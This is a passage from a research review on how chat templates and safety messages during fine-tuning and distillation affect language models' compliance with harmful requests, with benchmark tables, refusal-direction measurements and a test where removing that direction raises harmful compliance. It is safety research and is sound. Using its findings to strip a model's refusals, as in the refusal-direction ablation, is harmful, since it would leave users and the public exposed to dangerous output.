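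Results on the other datasets went in the same direction. Llama 2 fine-tuned on OpenOrca, a broad set of instructions, carried out 21.50% of the harmful requests when both stages used the safety message and 2.50% under the rule. It also did better on science questions under the rule. These figures come from a single run. After fine-tuning on ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations, the rates were only 3.75% and 1.50%. Mistral 7B Instruct followed the same pattern as Llama 2 on GSM8K.

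A developer could instead add examples of refusals to the new data. Lyu and colleagues mixed in 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies. In one run with the safety message present in both training and testing, this cut compliance with harmful requests from 15.75% to 2.50%. The examples helped less with unfamiliar requests. On 100 prompts that began like a GSM8K problem and ended by asking for a post promoting dangerous behaviour, compliance fell from 38% to 12%. Under the rule, compliance on these prompts was 5% without any refusal examples.

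*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested the rule on a harder problem, in which some of the fine-tuning data are harmful. Averaged across different proportions of harmful data, the rule gave a harmful score of 11.70%, the lowest among the existing methods. The paper's own method reached 4.02%.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, reversed the rule by training with a safety message and testing without it. They trained a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The message made safe replies more common during training, which gave the method more good behaviour to reward. They left it out of the tests because users of open-weight models may not include one. After training, the model produced less unsafe output and kept most of its mathematical ability.

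The two approaches are compatible because they teach different things. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, greater compliance was an unwanted side effect of learning mathematics, and changing the format limited how far it spread. Latif and colleagues were training the model to be safe, so they needed the effect of that training to persist when the format changed.

### Distillation with and without the chat template

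Budathoki and colleagues (September 2026) asked whether format matters in the same way for distillation. In distillation, the smaller model, called the student, learns from written replies and also from the probabilities that the larger model, called the teacher, assigns to each possible next token. The loss was

loss = (1 − α) · [−log q(y | x)] + α · KL(p ‖ q)

where x is the request, y is the written reply, q is the student's distribution and p is the teacher's. The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss. The second is zero when the student's predictions equal the teacher's. The researchers set α to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight.

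Budathoki and colleagues measured how three small instruct models responded to a missing template, then used these models as students in distillation. Each student learned from a larger model of the same family on about 11,400 harmless examples from Dolly, a set of instructions with human-written answers. One version of each student was trained on examples in its own chat template, and the other on the same examples with plain instruction and response labels. Every test in the table below used the chat template. Usefulness is the average score on four sets of instructions, measured by ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of a reply with that of a reference answer.

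| Student | Measure | Before distillation | Trained with plain labels | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench compliance | 26.72 | 27.36 | 30.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench compliance | 12.18 | 29.81 | 39.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Usefulness | 19.84 | 24.75 | 29.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench compliance | 16.04 | 19.18 | 51.36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench compliance | 11.56 | 14.25 | 19.56 |
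| Gemma 2 2B | Usefulness | 22.35 | 23.63 | 30.18 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench compliance | 36.29 | 34.93 | 40.99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench compliance | 17.69 | 17.81 | 30.81 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Usefulness | 22.46 | 23.96 | 28.95 |

Training with the chat template made every student less safe than training with plain labels did. The difference was largest for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, where harmful compliance rose by 35.32 points with the template and by 3.14 points without it.

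Llama is an exception to the idea that plain labels preserve safety, because its compliance on HarmBench rose by 17.63 points even without the chat template. This rise may be peculiar to one run, since with two other versions of the distillation loss, the plain-label student's compliance was about 12.5%, close to its original rate. The chat-template student's compliance was about 26.5% with those two losses, and the chat template was worse than plain labels under all three.

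### The cost in usefulness

Plain labels also gave smaller gains in usefulness, at about half of the chat template's gain for Llama, a quarter for Qwen and a sixth for Gemma. The students trained with plain labels may therefore have stayed safer because less of everything they learned carried over to the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the plain-label Llama student was less useful than a version fine-tuned in the chat template without a teacher, yet complied more on HarmBench. Their argument is weak because it depends on the same unusual figure of 29.81%.

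The loss of usefulness may also be smaller than it looks. A student can raise its ROUGE-L score by copying the style of Dolly's answers, even if its own answers are no better. On Vicuna, one of the four sets, the chat-template students all scored lower than before distillation, while the plain-label students scored slightly higher. Having human readers compare the answers would better measure how much usefulness a developer gives up.

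### Where the damage appears

The students trained with plain labels also became less safe, but mainly in the plain format. When Budathoki and colleagues tested them with plain labels on SORRY-Bench, compliance with harmful requests was 15 points higher than before distillation for Llama, 21 for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. In the chat template, compliance changed by about three points at most. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that training reduces safety most in the format used for training.

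Training in the chat template raised compliance in the plain format as well, by 19 points for Llama, 52 for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. Llama 2 behaved similarly after training with INST markers. In these experiments, safety losses spread readily from the chat format to plain text but much less in the other direction.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the role markers are the cause. A model has learned to refuse harmful requests when these markers are present, and training it on thousands of ordinary replies that follow the same markers may weaken that association. The content of the replies also matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a model on its own answers to Dolly questions and found far less harm than with the human-written answers. The association may survive when the new replies resemble what the model would have written anyway.

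### The internal direction linked to refusal

Budathoki and colleagues checked whether distillation had changed the students internally. They located the refusal-related direction in each model's internal activity, the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then compared it before and after distillation using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

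For Gemma, the similarity was 0.99 after training with plain labels and 0.53 after training with the chat template. The figures were 0.99 and 0.54 for Qwen, and 0.97 and 0.75 for Llama. In Gemma, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction fell from 369 to 176 with the chat template, but only to 356 with plain labels.

These measurements support the explanation based on role markers. But the harmless prompts came from Dolly, the same collection the students had trained on, so part of the shift may reflect familiarity with Dolly rather than a change in refusal. The measure also doesn't explain Llama's unusual result, in which the plain-label student kept nearly the original direction while its compliance on HarmBench more than doubled.

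A small intervention experiment gives some evidence that the direction affects behaviour. On 40 harmful prompts, removing the direction from the chat-template students raised compliance from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. Adding the original direction to the plain-label students lowered compliance in all three families.

### Different templates for teacher and student

The teacher can receive a request with plain labels while the student receives it in the chat template, as long as both make predictions for the same reply. Budathoki and colleagues used this setup to look for the source of the damage. The table gives harmful compliance in percent, again tested in the chat template.

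| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | Plain labels | 27.36 | 29.81 | 19.18 | 14.25 |
| Plain labels | Chat template | 26.36 | 11.44 | 16.90 | 12.50 |
| Chat template | Plain labels | 28.33 | 13.44 | 18.33 | 12.75 |
| Chat template | Chat template | 30.86 | 39.75 | 51.36 | 19.56 |

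The figures better support the conclusion that serious damage required both models to use the chat template than the researchers' conclusion that the student's template is the main cause. When only the student used the chat template, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose 2.29 points above its original rate, a smaller rise than when both models used plain labels.

It is unclear why a teacher prompted with plain labels would protect the student. Ordinary fine-tuning in the chat template, without a teacher, raised Gemma's rate to 53.18%, so the damage can occur without a chat-format teacher. The teacher's plain-format predictions may limit the changes that training on the written answers alone would cause, but the experiment did not test this.

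### Mixing the two formats

Budathoki and colleagues also trained student models on the same examples while varying the share formatted in the chat template, with the rest in plain labels. Compliance on SORRY-Bench rose with that share. For Gemma, compliance was 19.18% with no examples in the chat template, 38.94% with half, 44.39% with four-fifths and 51.36% with all of them.

The half-and-half version offered a better trade-off than the researchers' view of mixing as a limited remedy would suggest. It gave both Llama and Gemma about 90% of the usefulness that full chat training added over plain labels alone. It also brought about 60% of the added compliance on SORRY-Bench for Gemma, but less than a quarter for Llama. A developer who wants useful replies and can accept some loss of safety might reasonably choose it, though for Gemma the loss is still large.

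### When training without a template does harm

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that leaving out the template was the less cautious choice, contrary to what the results above might suggest. They taught invented facts to eight instruct models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures an imaginary disease. The training data were short statements of the facts, each worded ten ways.

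Training on the statements without any chat template "strongly degraded" the models' ability to follow instructions. The paper mentions this only in describing its training settings and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Putting each statement inside a user message and never using the assistant's turn solved the problem. The models then learned the facts and could answer questions about them, while their performance on control questions about real things stayed close to its original level.

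*Magpie* showed that instruct models can write both the user's turn and the assistant's. The wrapping may have helped by confining the habit of writing bare statements to the user's turn, which kept it out of the assistant's replies.

Several differences could explain why training without a template did harm here but helped preserve safety in distillation:

- **The examples.** Budathoki and colleagues' plain format still had an instruction, a reply and a label before each. Davidson and colleagues trained on statements with no reply, which is closer to pretraining and could revive the habit of continuing text. The results of *Broken Tokens?*, where plain labels worked but joining instruction and reply directly did not, point the same way.
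- **The amount of change.** Budathoki and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Davidson and colleagues updated all the parameters, which gives training more scope to disturb existing skills.
- **The measure.** Harmful compliance and ROUGE-L can miss a loss of instruction following. A student could refuse as before and still get worse at keeping to a word limit or a required layout.

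The first difference seems the most important, because it explains why a boundary between request and reply would protect instruction following even without special tokens. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same facts, written either as bare statements or as labelled questions and answers. They would train each format with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, then score every copy on IFEval in the chat template.

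### Training on several formats

If a model depends on one format because it was trained on only one, training on many should help. Most researchers who have tried this varied the wording of the task rather than the delimiters. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four base models with up to eight billion parameters on 48 datasets, each with several wordings of the task, and tested them on 11 datasets from unseen tasks.

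Training on varied wordings helped, especially in the small models. It worked best when each batch (the examples used in one training step) had a single wording. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the ROUGE-L score under the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363. But across the methods, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40% to 57% of performance, and several methods lowered the worst score for Llama 3.1 8B.

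The gradients suggest why using many wordings in one step works less well. Gradients for different wordings of the same example partly overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. But for 57% to 64% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs, so they partly cancel when averaged. In a related thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tried to reduce this cancellation by averaging, for each parameter, only the gradients whose sign matched the majority. This nearly halved the variation in each example's score across wordings in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

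Research on agents comes closer to the chat template because it varies the format of tool calls and their results. An agent runs in a scaffold, a program with its own system message, tool definitions and rules for taking turns. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a model performed steadily in several scaffolds, and credits the variety of formats in the training data. *DCAS* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 still relied on the conventions of its training scaffolds, even though it had learned from agent records in many formats. Another model in that study, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, solved only 8.4% of a set of programming tasks in one scaffold, mostly because the software could not read its tool calls.

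The developers of *ZGCM-1* (2026) instead gave the training data for each kind of task the same roles, tool definitions and answer conventions that would apply in use, because mismatches substantially lowered the model's performance as an agent. Lyu and colleagues give the opposite advice about safety messages, but they wanted to stop a side effect of training from carrying over into use, whereas the ZGCM-1 developers wanted a new skill to carry over in full.

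None of these studies trained a model on several complete chat templates and then tested it on one it had never seen. Budathoki and colleagues came closest by training students on a mixture of chat and plain formats, but they tested those students only in the chat template, so it is unknown whether the students depended on it any less. Lyu and colleagues propose varying the templates during the original safety training to make a model less sensitive to some changes of format but more sensitive to the instructions in a safety message.
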